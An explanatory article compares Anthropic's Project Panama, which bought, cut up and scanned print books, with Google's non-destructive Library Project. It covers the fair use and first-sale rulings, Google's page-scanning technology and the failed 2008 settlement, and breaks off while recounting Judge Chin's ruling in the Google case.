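# Anthropic's Project Panama and Google Books: two ways of scanning millions of books

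## The two projects and the law they turn on

Google Books and Project Panama are two attempts to turn the world's printed books into computer files. Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries in 2004 and returned the books afterward. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, began buying print books in bulk in 2024 for what it internally called Project Panama. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the loose pages and threw the paper away. Neither company asked the authors for permission. Authors sued both companies, and US judges held both kinds of scanning lawful.

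Google and Anthropic had much the same ambition. In 2010, Google estimated that there were about 130 million distinct titles in the world and said it intended to scan them all. By its own count, it had passed 40 million in 2019, a little under a third of that total. *Anthropic is "destructively scanning" millions of books* (Bruggeman, 2026) quotes an internal Anthropic plan to "destructively scan all the books in the world", and the company has scanned millions of them.

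Most of the facts in the table below come from the two court decisions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, decided *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* in 2015. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in the Northern District of California, decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* in 2025. The Google column covers only the Library Project, the part of Google Books that scans books lent by libraries. Publishers also send Google books under contract, and those raise no copyright dispute.

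| | Google's Library Project | Anthropic's Project Panama |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From 2004 | From 2024 |
| Source of the books | Loans from research libraries | Bulk purchases from distributors and retailers, often of used copies |
| Fate of the paper | Back to the library | Cut up, then discarded |
| Purpose | A search engine for the text of books | A permanent in-house library, used among other things to train Claude |
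| Who can use the scans | Anyone can search them and see a few lines of a copyrighted book; each library can download files of its own books | Anthropic's own staff |
| Court ruling | Fair use (October 2015) | Fair use for the purchased books (June 2025) |

### Bought books and pirated books

The last row applies only to books that Anthropic purchased. Before it bought any print books for its library, the company also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without the rights holders' permission. It kept the pirated files and the scans of purchased books together in one permanent store, which the court called its central library. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was lawful but that fair use did not excuse the pirated copies, and he sent only the pirated copies to trial. Two months later, in August 2025, Anthropic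 agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

So the settlement was about the downloads, but many reports get this wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that monitor, describes the buying and cutting of books and then gives "this practice" as the cause of the settlement, although a judge had already ruled for Anthropic on that practice.

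The mistake is easy to make because the same lawsuit exposed both the piracy and the scanning. Futurism's *Low Quality Internet Speak* mentions Project Panama and the $1.5 billion in the same sentence. That sentence is accurate, since Anthropic did settle the lawsuit that exposed the project, but a hurried reader could think the company paid the $1.5 billion for cutting up books.

Many titles were in both groups. Anthropic had five pirated copies of *The Herd*, a novel by Andrea Bartz, the first-named plaintiff, and later bought and scanned the book in print. Alsup wrote that the later purchase would not absolve the company of the earlier theft, though it might affect the damages.

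The U.S. Copyright Office's summaries list the outcome as "Fair use found" in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc* and "Mixed Result" in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

Alongside its account of Project Panama, Fortune (2026) reports that de Vries, a Dutch dealer in old and rare books, received a bulk order by email. The email did not mention AI or explain what the books were for. The order may have been related to AI training, but it isn't evidence about Anthropic.

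### What a scan contains, and why AI developers want books

A scan of a page is a picture. A computer stores the word "whale" in it as a pattern of light and dark dots, so a text search for "whale" will miss it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the picture into text. It finds the shapes on the page, matches them to letters and writes the letters to a file that a computer can search, count or copy. The result is rarely perfect, because smudges, torn pages and old typefaces cause errors, such as "modem" for "modern".

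Both companies kept the page images as well as the text. Google did so partly because OCR keeps improving, as the Second Circuit noted, and better software can later extract cleaner text from the same images. Anthropic's contractors produced a PDF of each book with page images and machine-readable text.

Up to this point the two projects produced much the same thing. Google then built an index like the one at the back of a book, but covering every word in millions of books. Anthropic used some of its text to train large language models, the kind of AI system behind Claude. In training, software splits the text into short fragments, converts each fragment into a number, and adjusts the model until it captures the statistical relationships between the fragments. The finished model can take in new text and write a reply.

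According to the Northern District of California, both sides agreed that Anthropic needed billions of words to train any one model. Training on books alone would have taken millions of books per model, and even a mixture in which books were only a small fraction would have taken hundreds of thousands.

The web supplies plenty of words too, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. A book follows one story or argument for tens of thousands of words, and an editor has usually gone over it. Anthropic wrote in internal documents that it wanted "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of", and Futurism quotes one of its co-founders on teaching models "how to write well" instead of "low quality internet speak". Fortune describes the same search for better text across the industry.

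Alsup accepted, for the purposes of his ruling, that Anthropic could have trained its models without books by paying staff to write good examples, paying engineers to improve bad ones, and spending more on computing. Using books was cheaper. One reason to scan paper copies is that out-of-print books, which made up most of Google's collection, often have no digital edition to buy.

### Fair use

Copyright gives authors, or whoever has acquired their rights, control over the copying of their work. Scanning a book from cover to cover makes a complete copy, so both companies appeared to need permission for every book still in copyright.

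Their defence was fair use, a rule in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that allows some copying without permission. Judges developed the rule long before Congress wrote it into the statute in 1976. The Second Circuit justifies the rule by the purpose of copyright, which is to expand public knowledge. Paying authors serves that purpose, but giving them absolute control over copying would sometimes work against it. The party that did the copying must prove that its use was fair.

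Section 107 lists four factors for a court to consider. The explanations here follow the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index*, a public guide to fair use rulings. The everyday examples are only illustrations.

1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask what the copier is doing with the work, and whether it is commercial. A critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel to show why the dialogue fails has a good claim, even though the newspaper is a business.
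2. The nature of the copied work. Imaginative writing gets more protection than factual writing, so a page from a short story is harder to justify copying than a page from a washing machine manual.
3. The amount copied. Two sentences from a long biography are easier to defend than two chapters. Importance counts as well as length, though: the Supreme Court once rejected a fair use defence over about 300 words, because they were "the heart of the book".
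4. The effect on the market for the original. If a teacher photocopies a workbook for thirty pupils, the publisher may lose thirty sales.

Judges weigh the factors together, case by case, with no set formula and no number of words that is always safe to copy. In practice, some factors count for more than others. In 1985 the Supreme Court called market harm the most important factor, and in 1994 it stressed the purpose of the use. The nature of the work has rarely decided a case.

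Under the third factor, courts ask whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose. They have sometimes accepted the copying of an entire work, so scanning whole books is not necessarily a problem. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the purpose, and so on whether the use is "transformative".

The U.S. Copyright Office describes a transformative use as one that adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and does not substitute for the original. Plagiarism-checking software, for example, copies a student's whole essay unchanged, but only to compare it with other texts, and nobody reads that copy in place of the essay. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that this kind of copying was transformative.

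Whether a use is "transformative" depends mainly on whether the copy serves a different purpose from the original. The term is a little misleading, because it suggests that the test is how much the copier alters the work. A film version alters a novel a great deal, but the film-maker still needs the author's permission, because the right to make adaptations ("derivative works") belongs to the copyright owner. The Second Circuit warned against taking the word too literally for this reason.

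The same court said that a novel recast as an e-book is a standard example of a derivative work. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the Anthropic ruling, in which Alsup treated converting a paper book to a digital file as transformative.

### First sale

Fair use concerns making copies, while a separate rule, first sale, concerns what the owner of an existing copy may do with it. Under section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, anyone who owns a lawfully made copy may "sell or otherwise dispose of" it without asking the copyright owner. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2013) illustrates this with the novel *Herzog*. Nobody may distribute copies of the novel without the copyright owner's permission, but once a particular copy has been lawfully sold, its new owner may pass it on.

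Second-hand bookshops depend on this rule, and the website Literary Hub uses them as its example in an article on Project Panama. The owner of a book may also give it away, cut it up for a collage or recycle it. The article wrongly presents the project as a way of exploiting Alsup's ruling, but Anthropic had already scanned millions of books by the time he ruled.

First sale doesn't give the owner of a copy the right to make another. According to the Copyright Alliance's *First Sale in the Digital Environment* (2021), the rule covers distribution but not reproduction. The Alliance represents rights holders and has an interest in a narrow reading, but the statute's wording supports it on this point. Section 109(a) lets the owner dispose of "that copy", meaning the one the owner already has. Someone who buys a used paperback can sell it the next day, but can't rely on first sale to photocopy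 it first and keep the photocopy.

The first-sale doctrine allowed Anthropic to buy used books without paying their authors, cut them up and discard them. But each scan was a new copy, so Anthropic needed fair use to make it.

Google never owned the library books, so first sale gave it no rights over them. It had to return them because they belonged to the libraries, not because of copyright. Google needed fair use for its scans, just as Anthropic did. What happened to the paper books did matter to fair use in Anthropic's case, because Alsup counted it in the company's favour that each scan had replaced a purchased book without adding to the number of copies.

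## From 2002: how Google scanned library books without cutting them

Google had to return the library books, so it needed a way to scan them without cutting the bindings. The work began in 2002 under the code name Project Ocean, two years before the public heard of it. Nobody seemed to know then how long it would take to scan every book in the world. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and Marissa Mayer, an early product manager, tried it with one 300-page book, turning the pages in time with a metronome. According to Google's own history of the project, this took 40 minutes. That account mentions only page-turning, but Backchannel's *How Google Book Search Got Lost* (2017) also describes a digital camera on a stand.

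Page then approached the University of Michigan, where he had studied. The library expected scanning its seven million volumes to take 1,000 years. Page told the university's president that Google could help do it in six. By March 2012, about 5.5 million of Michigan's volumes had been scanned. Page had been too optimistic, but the library's estimate implied a pace of only about 7,000 volumes a year.

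In 2003 a member of the team bought books at a charity fair in Phoenix, Arizona, to test non-destructive scanning. Google says that after many rounds of experiments, the team developed a method much gentler than the usual high-speed ones.

Google announced the Library Project on 14 December 2004, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Book Review* (2021). The first partners were Harvard, Michigan, Stanford, Oxford and the New York Public Library, which together held more than 15 million volumes. Oxford's agreement covered more than a million out-of-copyright books from the nineteenth century, while Page had asked Michigan for its whole collection.

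### From the shelf to the search index

The libraries chose which books to send. Stephane Jaskiewicz, the engineer who led the team in 2017, told Backchannel that in the early years Google scanned everything on every shelf. After a while it was getting many duplicates, so it began giving the libraries "pick lists".

A book also had to be strong enough for Google to scan. The University of Virginia's contract required volumes to be bound and in good condition, so its staff reshelved brittle books and any that needed more than two hours of repair. Librarians at Michigan and elsewhere scanned the most fragile books themselves. They managed up to 600 pages a day, according to History News Network's *Scanning World's Every Book, Including Oldest Bible*.

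Trucks carried the rest to Google's scanning centres. Marini (2023), in *How the Google Books team moved 90,000 books across a continent*, describes carts that held about 270 books each. Google made them of wood or metal because plastic is not neutral in contact with books. For the National Library of Israel's books, Google used refrigerated sea containers with an alarm that went off if the air became warm or damp enough to risk mould.

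*Torching the Modern-Day Library of Alexandria*, James Somers's 2017 article in The Atlantic, gives the fullest description of a scanning centre. The centre that handled Stanford's books was a converted office building on Google's campus, with a few dozen scanning stations in rows. At each station, the open book lay in a motorised cradle that adjusted to its spine. An operator turned the pages by hand and pressed a foot pedal to fire four cameras, two for each half of the book.

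The pages of an open book curve down into the spine, so in a photograph the lines of text bend and the letters near the middle look squashed. Other scanning systems dealt with this by flattening and aligning every page before each photograph, which Somers identifies as a major cause of delay. Google left the page curved, measured the curve, and corrected the picture afterwards.

Google applied for a patent on part of this method in September 2004 and received it in March 2009, under the title *Detection of grooves in scanned images*.

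1. A projector shines an infrared pattern, rather like a maze, onto the open pages.
2. An infrared camera with several lenses photographs the pattern from slightly different positions. The distances between the lenses are known, so software can compare the pictures and work out the height of the paper at each point, much as two eyes judge depth.
3. Software looks for the groove where the two pages meet, by giving points on the surface a score.
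4. Other software uses the groove and the height map to "de-warp" the ordinary photographs, bending the curved lines of text back into straight ones.

The score in the third step is (z₁ − z₀) + (z₋₁ − z₀), where z₀ is the height of a point and z₋₁ and z₁ are the heights of its neighbours to the left and right. If one neighbour is 4 millimetres higher than the point and the other is 5 millimetres higher, the score is 9, which suggests the bottom of a dip. A point on the flat platform scores about zero, and a point on the crest of a curving page scores below zero. The software can also favour points near the middle, where the groove normally lies. It then searches for the line across the book with the highest total score, and repeats the search with more closely spaced points around the best candidate.

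Companies don't always build what they patent. Somers describes a laser range finder that laid a three-dimensional grid over the page, rather than the patent's infrared maze. Both devices measure the curve of the page, and Jaskiewicz said that Google revised its stations every six months, so both accounts may be right for different years. Google kept the machines secret. The Register (2009) thought the patented system was probably already in use, but its only evidence was that the Bodleian, Oxford's main library, had kept a Guardian reporter out of its scanning room two years earlier.

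After de-warping, software straightened, cropped and tidied the page images before OCR, according to a paper by the Google engineer Luc Vincent that Dempsey summarises in *Google Book Search and document understanding*. Once OCR had extracted the text, further programs picked out page numbers and footnotes. At its peak the project had about 50 full-time software engineers.

Google returned the book to the library. At the University of Colorado, this took about two months, according to University of Colorado Libraries' *University Libraries digitizes thousands books Google Books project* (2024).

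### 1,000 or 6,000 pages an hour

Somers reports that one Google station with one operator scanned 1,000 pages an hour. Some online reference accounts also give "up to 6,000 pages an hour" and cite his article, but that figure does not appear in it. It may describe several stations together or a later machine, but that is a guess.

The table compares both figures with the 2002 test. The last column assumes that the operator photographs two facing pages at a time.

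| Pages an hour | What the figure measures | Time for 300 pages | One page turn every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Page and Mayer's test in 2002 | 40 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1,000 | One Google station and its operator | 18 minutes | 7.2 seconds |
| 6,000 | Unclear | 3 minutes | 1.2 seconds |

Someone who has to turn a page, move both hands away and press a pedal can comfortably do so every seven seconds. They are unlikely to manage it every 1.2 seconds through a working day, especially with an old library book, so the slower rate is the better one to use for a single station.

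*Scan This Book* (2006), in the New York Times, also gives a speed of 1,000 pages an hour, but for a different machine, a Swiss robot at Stanford that was about the size of a small SUV and turned the pages itself. The robot's speed isn't evidence about Google's own stations. Stanford University Libraries put its specified maximum at 1,160 pages an hour and noted that actual rates depended on the size of the book, the resolution and the time spent loading.

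### How many books

The Register reported in May 2009 that Google had scanned over seven million books. The total was more than 20 million by the Second Circuit's ruling in October 2015, and Somers and Backchannel both put it at about 25 million in 2017. At 1,000 pages an hour, turning the pages of 25 million 300-page books would take 7.5 million hours, or about 3,750 people working full time for a year. Somers reports an estimated cost of $400 million, or $16 a book.

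Lee's *15 years of Google Books* (2019) gives a total of more than 40 million books in over 400 languages. It credits publishers as well as libraries, so the total isn't a count of scanned library books. Jaskiewicz's team was still adding books in 2017, but much more slowly than at the peak around 2010–11, so subtracting 25 million from the 2019 total would not show that Google scanned 15 million books in two years.

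The newest count, in Marini's January 2023 article, is still "more than 40 million", now in more than 500 languages. Scanning has continued since. Colorado was sending books in 2024, and UC Davis Library's *Libraries Collaborate on Mass Book Digitization Pilot Project* describes how five American university libraries coordinated what they sent to Google between 2023 and 2025.

### What the libraries got

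Google paid for the scanning. The libraries downloaded the page images and text of their own books, but not of each other's, through a website called the Google Return Interface. By the 2015 ruling, they had downloaded at least 2.7 million copies this way.

The contracts limited what the libraries could do with the files. Michigan published its contract, as Google noted in *Information for publishers and authors about the Library Project*. The university could use the scans in services on its own website, but it had to block automated access and make reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from downloading the files for commercial purposes, passing them on or collecting them in bulk. Only people who needed the files were allowed access to them.

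Stanford's contract appeared looser, letting the university share copies with other research libraries, schools and government institutions, and letting authorised people download or print up to a tenth of the whole collection. But it also required Stanford to obey copyright law, and the Second Circuit read the permissions as applying only where copyright law allowed them. The courts approved the library copies as well as Google's own.

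Pooling the files made them more useful. In October 2008 twelve universities, most of them in the American Midwest, joined the eleven libraries of the University of California to found HathiTrust, a shared digital library run by the University of Michigan. *Hathi* is Hindi for elephant, an animal known for its long memory. Many of HathiTrust's volumes are Google scans. Others come from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, or from the libraries' own scanners. By September 2024 HathiTrust held more than 18 million volumes, of which 6.7 million were in the public domain in the United States. Anyone can search the full text, but HathiTrust restricts the reading of books still in copyright. The collection is still growing, and according to Price (2026), in *Final Report Available*, it also receives the scans from the five-library pilot.

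So the libraries that supplied the books also control copies of many of Google's scans through HathiTrust, which would still have them if Google closed its book search.

### Errors in the scans and the catalogue

Some faults came from turning pages by hand. Shells and Pebbles' *Lost in Digitization* (2015) describes images that an operator took too early, with the page still moving or a hand still on it, and tightly bound books that sprang shut. Users have also found pages that were missing, blurred, upside down or out of order. Google dropped colour to get sharper detail, and its processing often favoured text at the expense of illustrations.

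If a thumb covers a word in a scan, better OCR can't recover it because the word isn't in the image, so someone has to go back to the printed page.

Google Books also has errors in its metadata, the catalogue information about each book, which can be wrong even when the scan is perfect. Researchers who checked 400 randomly chosen records found a mistake in the title, author, publisher or year of about 36% of them. A wrong date is a nuisance to someone reading one book, but it can spoil the results of a historian counting how often a word appears in each decade. In 2009 the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg searched for books published before 1950 that contained the word "internet" and got 527 results. Google blamed most of the errors on outside contractors, while Nunberg also suspected that software had misread copyright pages, according to Design Observer's *Why Is Google Giving Us the Finger*.

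### The condition of the returned books

The claim that Google's books survived scanning applies to the volumes it borrowed from libraries. Evidence from libraries can't show what happened to any printed copies that publishers supplied.

Even for library books, there is little evidence on whether scanning caused damage, and the best of it comes from the Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR), an American non-profit. CLIR's *Large-Scale Digitization Initiatives* describes a questionnaire sent to 20 libraries in the United States, Britain and Canada in July 2007. CLIR's *Implications of LSDIs for Book Collections* reports that most of the libraries that replied had seen very little or no damage. But the survey also covered scanning by Microsoft and by the Open Content Alliance, a separate digitisation group, and it relied on what the libraries themselves had noticed. CLIR found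 no systematic study of how scanning had affected the condition of the books. That same summer, a panel of Google's partner libraries named damaged books as one of their challenges. When a book came back damaged, it could be hard to tell whether an operator had mishandled it or decades of poor storage had weakened it.

Some books probably ended up in better condition. Librarians at the University of Illinois found deteriorating volumes while preparing shipments for Google and other scanning operations, and repaired them, according to the university News Bureau's *Digitization project yielding searchable texts, preserving original books*.

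A professor from Brown University asked the library at Colorado about a Victorian periodical it had sent to Google. The question led the librarians to discover that the volume came from a set the periodical's editors had once owned, with their notes in the margins. The librarians moved the volume to the rare books collection.

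## 2004 to 2011: objections to Google Books and the failed settlement

People began arguing about the Library Project within days of Google's announcement in December 2004. Authors and publishers objected that Google was copying books without asking, and in 2005 they sued. Some librarians had different worries, and many scholars were delighted.

### Early reactions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, made the case for the project in the New York Times in 2006, imagining a universal library in which a reader could jump from any footnote to the book it cited. By Kelly's figures, about 15% of the world's books were out of copyright and 10% were in print. The other 75% were no longer on sale, and it was often unclear who owned the rights. Kelly had spent two years tracing the rights to one such book as far as Random House, and three years later the company still couldn't say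 whether it owned them.

Kelly called all of these books "orphaned", but an orphan work usually means a book still in copyright whose owner nobody can find. Many out-of-print books have owners who are easy to find.

The literary scholar John Sutherland, whom Dempsey quotes, called the scanning of libraries the start of "the greatest act of recovered memory" in human history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also took Google's side in *Google's Card Catalog Should Be Left Open* (2005), which came out the day after the first lawsuit.

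Michael Gorman, the president-elect of the American Library Association, thought the project was largely a waste of money. Open Access News' *Google's library project and serious research* (2004) reproduces much of his argument. Gorman was happy for libraries to digitise dictionaries, because people can use the information in them in small pieces. But he called databases of whole scholarly books "expensive exercises in futility", because a scholarly book contains an argument, and a few lines from page 142 mean little to someone who hasn't read the first 141 pages.

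The blogger Kevin Drum replied in Washington Monthly's *Google and the Human Spirit* (2004) that Gorman was being narrow-minded. Drum pointed out that people don't read every library book from cover to cover either, but browse and take notes from a chapter here and there. Both had a point, since snippets help people find out which book to fetch, even though they are a poor way to read one.

Jean-Noël Jeanneney, the president of the French national library, objected that Google's first five partners were all American or British. In a January 2005 article for Le Monde, he warned that an American selection of books would shape how future generations saw the world. Kessler (2005) translated the article into English in *Google digital library vs. France?*. Jeanneney had helped to run the bicentenary of the French Revolution in 1989, and he recalled English-language accounts in which gallant British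 aristocrats, as in *The Scarlet Pimpernel*, crowded out the Rights of Man. Copyright concerned him less, according to *Virtually brought to book* in Times Higher Education.

Jeanneney wanted the European Union to pay for an alternative. The French library's digital collection, Gallica, had 80,000 works online, and its yearly budget was less than a thousandth of what Google reportedly planned to spend. But in 2008 Lyon's municipal library agreed to let Google digitise half a million out-of-copyright titles, according to ArtsJournal's *French Resistance To Google Book Project Is Crumbling* (2008). That would add French books to the index, though an American company would still run it.

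### The opt-out policy

Google originally planned to scan entire library collections for Google Books, earlier called Google Print, and remove a book from its index only if the publisher asked, according to *More on changes to Google Print* (Suber, 2005). On 11 August 2005 Google began to let any copyright owner tell it in advance which books not to scan, as Smith (2005) announced in *Making books easier to find*. To give owners time to decide, Google stopped scanning in-copyright books until November.

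The opt-out policy did not satisfy the publishers. Someone who wants to copy a whole book normally has to get the owner's permission, but Google would treat silence as consent, even from an author who had never heard of the project. Patricia Schroeder, the president of the Association of American Publishers, said in Search Engine Watch's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out From Library Scanning Project* that this turned copyright law "on its ear".

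Google compared the policy to web search. Search engines copy web pages without asking, and a site's owner can keep them out with a small file called robots.txt. The comparison is weaker for a 1950s novel, because its author, unlike a website's owner, never chose to put the work online. Kelly, who admired the project, also noted that if a hundred companies started scanning books, an author might have to find and notify every one of them.

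The publishers proposed that Google use ISBNs, the identifying numbers on modern books, to work out whom to ask for permission. Google rejected this as too cumbersome, according to Schroeder. ISBNs date only from 1967, so they would have helped little with older books, whose copyright owners are often the hardest to trace.

Yahoo, the Internet Archive and others announced a rival project, the Open Content Alliance, in October 2005. Unlike Google, it included copyrighted books only with the owner's permission. "Yahoo is doing it correctly," Schroeder said in The Washington Post's *Publishers gang up on Google* (2005).

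The alliance started with 18,000 titles from the University of California, according to Printing Impressions' *Publishers Take Google to Court*. Microsoft joined and paid to scan about 750,000 books, but pulled out in May 2008. The alliance gradually ended, and the Internet Archive kept scanning alone. Asking copyright owners for permission first avoided the dispute that Google faced, but the alliance had no way to include books whose owners nobody could find.

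### The lawsuits of 2005

The Authors Guild, which had more than 8,000 members, sued Google on 20 September 2005 along with three writers: a biographer of Lincoln, a children's author and a former US Poet Laureate. They brought a class action, a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and asked for damages and an order to stop the copying. Nick Taylor, the Guild's president, said that only authors could decide "whether and how their works will be copied".

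Five large publishers sued on 19 October: McGraw-Hill, Pearson Education, Penguin, Simon & Schuster and John Wiley. They asked for a court order against unauthorised scanning, but not for damages. They did not object to book search itself, as all five were supplying books to Google under its separate programme for publishers. Open Access News' *Publishers join authors in suing Google* (2005) reprints a press release in which Schroeder said that the library project might help authors to sell more books, but objected that Google hadn't asked them.

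Google's defence was fair use. Google (2005) argued that copying a whole work can't always be illegal, because then nobody could record a television programme to watch later, and web search engines couldn't exist. It also doubted that authors would stop writing because their books had become easier to find.

Accounts differ on whether Google expected the lawsuits. Backchannel describes Google as naive and shocked by the opposition. Roberts (2017), in *Why Google Books Deserves Better Than These Obituaries*, disagrees, reporting that people at Google said in 2010 that they had long expected a lawsuit and had planned to settle it. But they said this five years after the lawsuits began, when it was easy to claim they had expected them.

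### The proposed settlement

The two sides announced a settlement on 28 October 2008, after two years of negotiations. Google would pay $125 million, according to the Association of American Publishers' *Authors, Publishers, and Google Reach Landmark Settlement* (2008). Hundreds of objections followed, and the parties revised the deal in November 2009.

A class settlement binds people who took no part in the negotiations, so a judge has to approve it. That job fell to Denny Chin in New York. Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, lists the main payments in the revised version:

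- $45 million for the owners of works that Google had already scanned. Each book would earn at least $60, and up to $300 if few owners made claims.
- $34.5 million, mainly to set up a Book Rights Registry. Authors and publishers would run it, and it would look for copyright owners and pass on their money.
- 63% of Google's future revenue from the books. Google would keep 10% for its costs and then pay out 70% of the rest.

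The rest of the $125 million was for legal fees. At $60 each, $45 million would cover 750,000 books, and Google promised to add more if the claims exceeded that amount.

The settlement would have given readers in the United States access to a great many out-of-print books. A breakdown in Asterisk magazine of the first seven million library books that Google scanned shows how much depended on these out-of-print books.

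| Type of book | Number in the first seven million | What readers saw without the settlement | What they would have seen with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of copyright | About 1 million | The whole book, free | The same |
| In copyright and in print | About 1 million | Snippets, or more if the publisher agreed | Nothing, unless the owner agreed |
| In copyright but out of print | About 5 million | Snippets | Up to 20% free and the whole book for sale, unless the owner objected |

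Libraries and universities could also have bought subscriptions to the whole collection. Readers would have seen less of some in-print books than before. Google (2008) said it would keep those books searchable but show no part of them unless they were in its publisher programme.

The National Federation of the Blind supported the settlement because it would have opened up far more books to people who can't read print.

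### Who objected, and why the court said no

The court received about 500 submissions, most of them opposed to the settlement. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that there were few objections for a class of hundreds of thousands or even millions. But about 6,800 authors and other rights holders left the class, a number that Chin considered extremely high.

Many objectors still disliked the opt-out rule, which now let Google sell entire books. A writer from Texas cited *Dust and Snow*, a memoir her grandfather self-published in 1988. He had since died, and the family knew that his three daughters owned the copyright, but Google would probably have failed to find a publisher and treated the book as an orphan.

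Amazon, Microsoft and the US Justice Department all warned that the settlement could give Google a monopoly. Google's rights were not exclusive, so an author could also license a book to Amazon. But the settlement would also have let Google use orphan works, which are books whose copyright owners can't be found. A competitor would have had nobody to negotiate with for those books, and would have risked being sued if it copied them. The Justice Department feared that only Google would be able to sell a complete digital library. Amazon and Microsoft had an obvious interest in stopping a rival, but the Department and the academic authors who raised the same concern did not.

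The Justice Department accepted that the parties could settle their dispute over past scanning and snippets, but objected to their using a class action to set up a new business. France and Germany also objected, partly because the deal still covered many foreign books. Privacy groups worried that Google would record what people read, page by page.

Chin rejected the settlement on 22 March 2011. Most of the usual tests favoured approval, and Chin thought the money was reasonable. Chin's main objections were to what Google would be allowed to do next:

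- The lawsuit was about scanning and snippets, but the deal would have let Google sell whole books. Google's own lawyer admitted that the company would never have tried to defend doing that without permission.
- Owners who did nothing would lose rights over the future use of their work. In an ordinary class action, they would only give up a claim for past harm.
- The plaintiffs didn't speak for everyone. Many academic authors wanted orphan works to be free for anyone to use, and owners who never came forward had nobody to protect their interests.
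- Google would have had a near-monopoly over unclaimed books, as a reward for copying them without permission.
- Congress, not a group of private companies and authors, should decide what happens to orphan works. Bills on the subject had failed in 2006 and 2008.

LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* notes that this closely followed the Justice Department's objections. But Chin didn't accept every complaint. He found that the class had received proper notice, and that the privacy concerns were real but not enough to justify rejecting the settlement.

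Chin suggested changing the settlement to opt-in, which would have solved many of these problems. But it would also have offered readers much less, because copyright owners who can't be found can't opt in. The authors and Google never agreed on a new version, and the courts later decided whether the scanning was fair use.

### Concern for the paper books

Chin sorted the main objections into seven groups, and none was about damage to the printed books. The publishers' lawyer told the court that they had sued over "scanning our books without permission, cover to cover". Chin mentioned the condition of the paper only as a point in Google's favour, since scanning would preserve old books falling apart in library stacks.

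A few people in the library world worried about the paper copies. The day after the announcement, Kessler (2004) warned in *Institut d'Histoire du Livre, & Google* that page-turning machines and careless packing could ruin brittle volumes, but also hoped that scanning would protect them because fewer people would need to handle the originals. In 2005 Thomas Mann wrote an article, listed in Digital Scholarship's *Google Books Bibliography*, urging libraries not to send their paper copies to remote storage yet. Google was returning the books, so there was no deliberate destruction to protest, unlike in Anthropic's later project.

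### Still only snippets

Without a settlement, most in-copyright library books remained visible only as snippets. In 2017 James Somers complained in The Atlantic that Google had a database of 25 million books and "nobody is allowed to read them", though anyone can read the out-of-copyright ones. Roberts called the complaint melodramatic and pointed out that people could still search for a phrase in almost any book and often see whole pages.

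The Asterisk article, written by a librarian, says Gorman was a better prophet than Kelly. Kelly expected technology to overwhelm copyright, and so far it hasn't opened these books to readers. But Gorman had opposed putting scholarly books online, even in full, while the later disappointment was that readers couldn't get them.

In 2015 the US Copyright Office recommended testing a different solution, in which one organisation would license out-of-print books on behalf of every copyright owner who didn't opt out. Congress hasn't acted on it. The European Union adopted a similar system for libraries and other cultural institutions in 2019. It keeps the opt-out that Google wanted, but legislators set the rules and no single company controls the books.

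## 2012 to 2016: why the courts held Google's scanning lawful

After Chin rejected the settlement in 2011, the courts had to decide whether Google's scanning was fair use. They did so in two overlapping lawsuits: the authors' original case against Google, and a 2011 case against HathiTrust, the shared digital library that holds many of Google's scans.

| Date | Court | Lawsuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
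| 10 October 2012 | Federal trial court in New York (Judge Harold Baer) | HathiTrust | Fair use |
| 14 November 2013 | Federal trial court in New York (Judge Denny Chin) | Google | Fair use |
| 10 June 2014 | Second Circuit | HathiTrust | Fair use for search and for disabled readers; no decision on replacement copies |
| 16 October 2015 | Second Circuit | Google | Fair use |
| 18 April 2016 | Supreme Court | Google | Refusal to hear the authors' appeal |

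### The case against the libraries

The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014) describes three ways in which HathiTrust used scans of copyrighted books:

- Anyone could search the collection. The results gave page numbers and the number of times a word appeared on each page, but none of the text.
- People with a certified print disability, such as blindness or being unable to hold a book, could have the full text. Only the University of Michigan offered this at the time.
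- A library that had lost a book could make a replacement from the scan, if it couldn't buy another copy at a fair price.

The authors argued that libraries couldn't rely on fair use at all, because section 108 of the Copyright Act sets out when a library may make copies. Judge Baer rejected this argument, which was crucial to his ruling, according to infoDOCKET's *Judge's Ruling a Win for Fair Use in Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2012). The appeal judges rejected it too, because a clause in section 108 preserves the right of fair use.

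Baer wrote that he could not "imagine a definition of fair use" that would exclude what the libraries were doing. The appeal judges were less effusive but mostly agreed, calling a searchable database of books "quintessentially transformative". According to The Laboratorium's *Google Books Round 86* (2014), they reasoned that authors write books for people to read, not to search. HathiTrust kept four copies of each scan, two on servers in different states and two on backup tapes, and the judges accepted this as a sensible precaution.

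According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, the judges also held that giving print-disabled readers the full text was fair use. It was not transformative, because these readers use a book for the same purpose as anyone else, but helping them was a valid purpose and the market for accessible editions was tiny. The judges did not decide whether replacement copies were lawful, because it was unclear whether these authors had the right to sue over them.

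Michigan had also planned to let library users read entire orphan works. It suspended the plan over concerns that its checks weren't separating orphan works from books still in print, so the courts did not rule on the plan either.

### Chin's ruling for Google

In 2012 Chin allowed three writers to represent American authors whose books Google had scanned. Google appealed, arguing that many of those authors, perhaps most, benefited from Google Books and didn't want the lawsuit. The Second Circuit thought this argument might have some merit. It told Chin to decide the fair use question first, because a win for Google could make the dispute over the class irrelevant.

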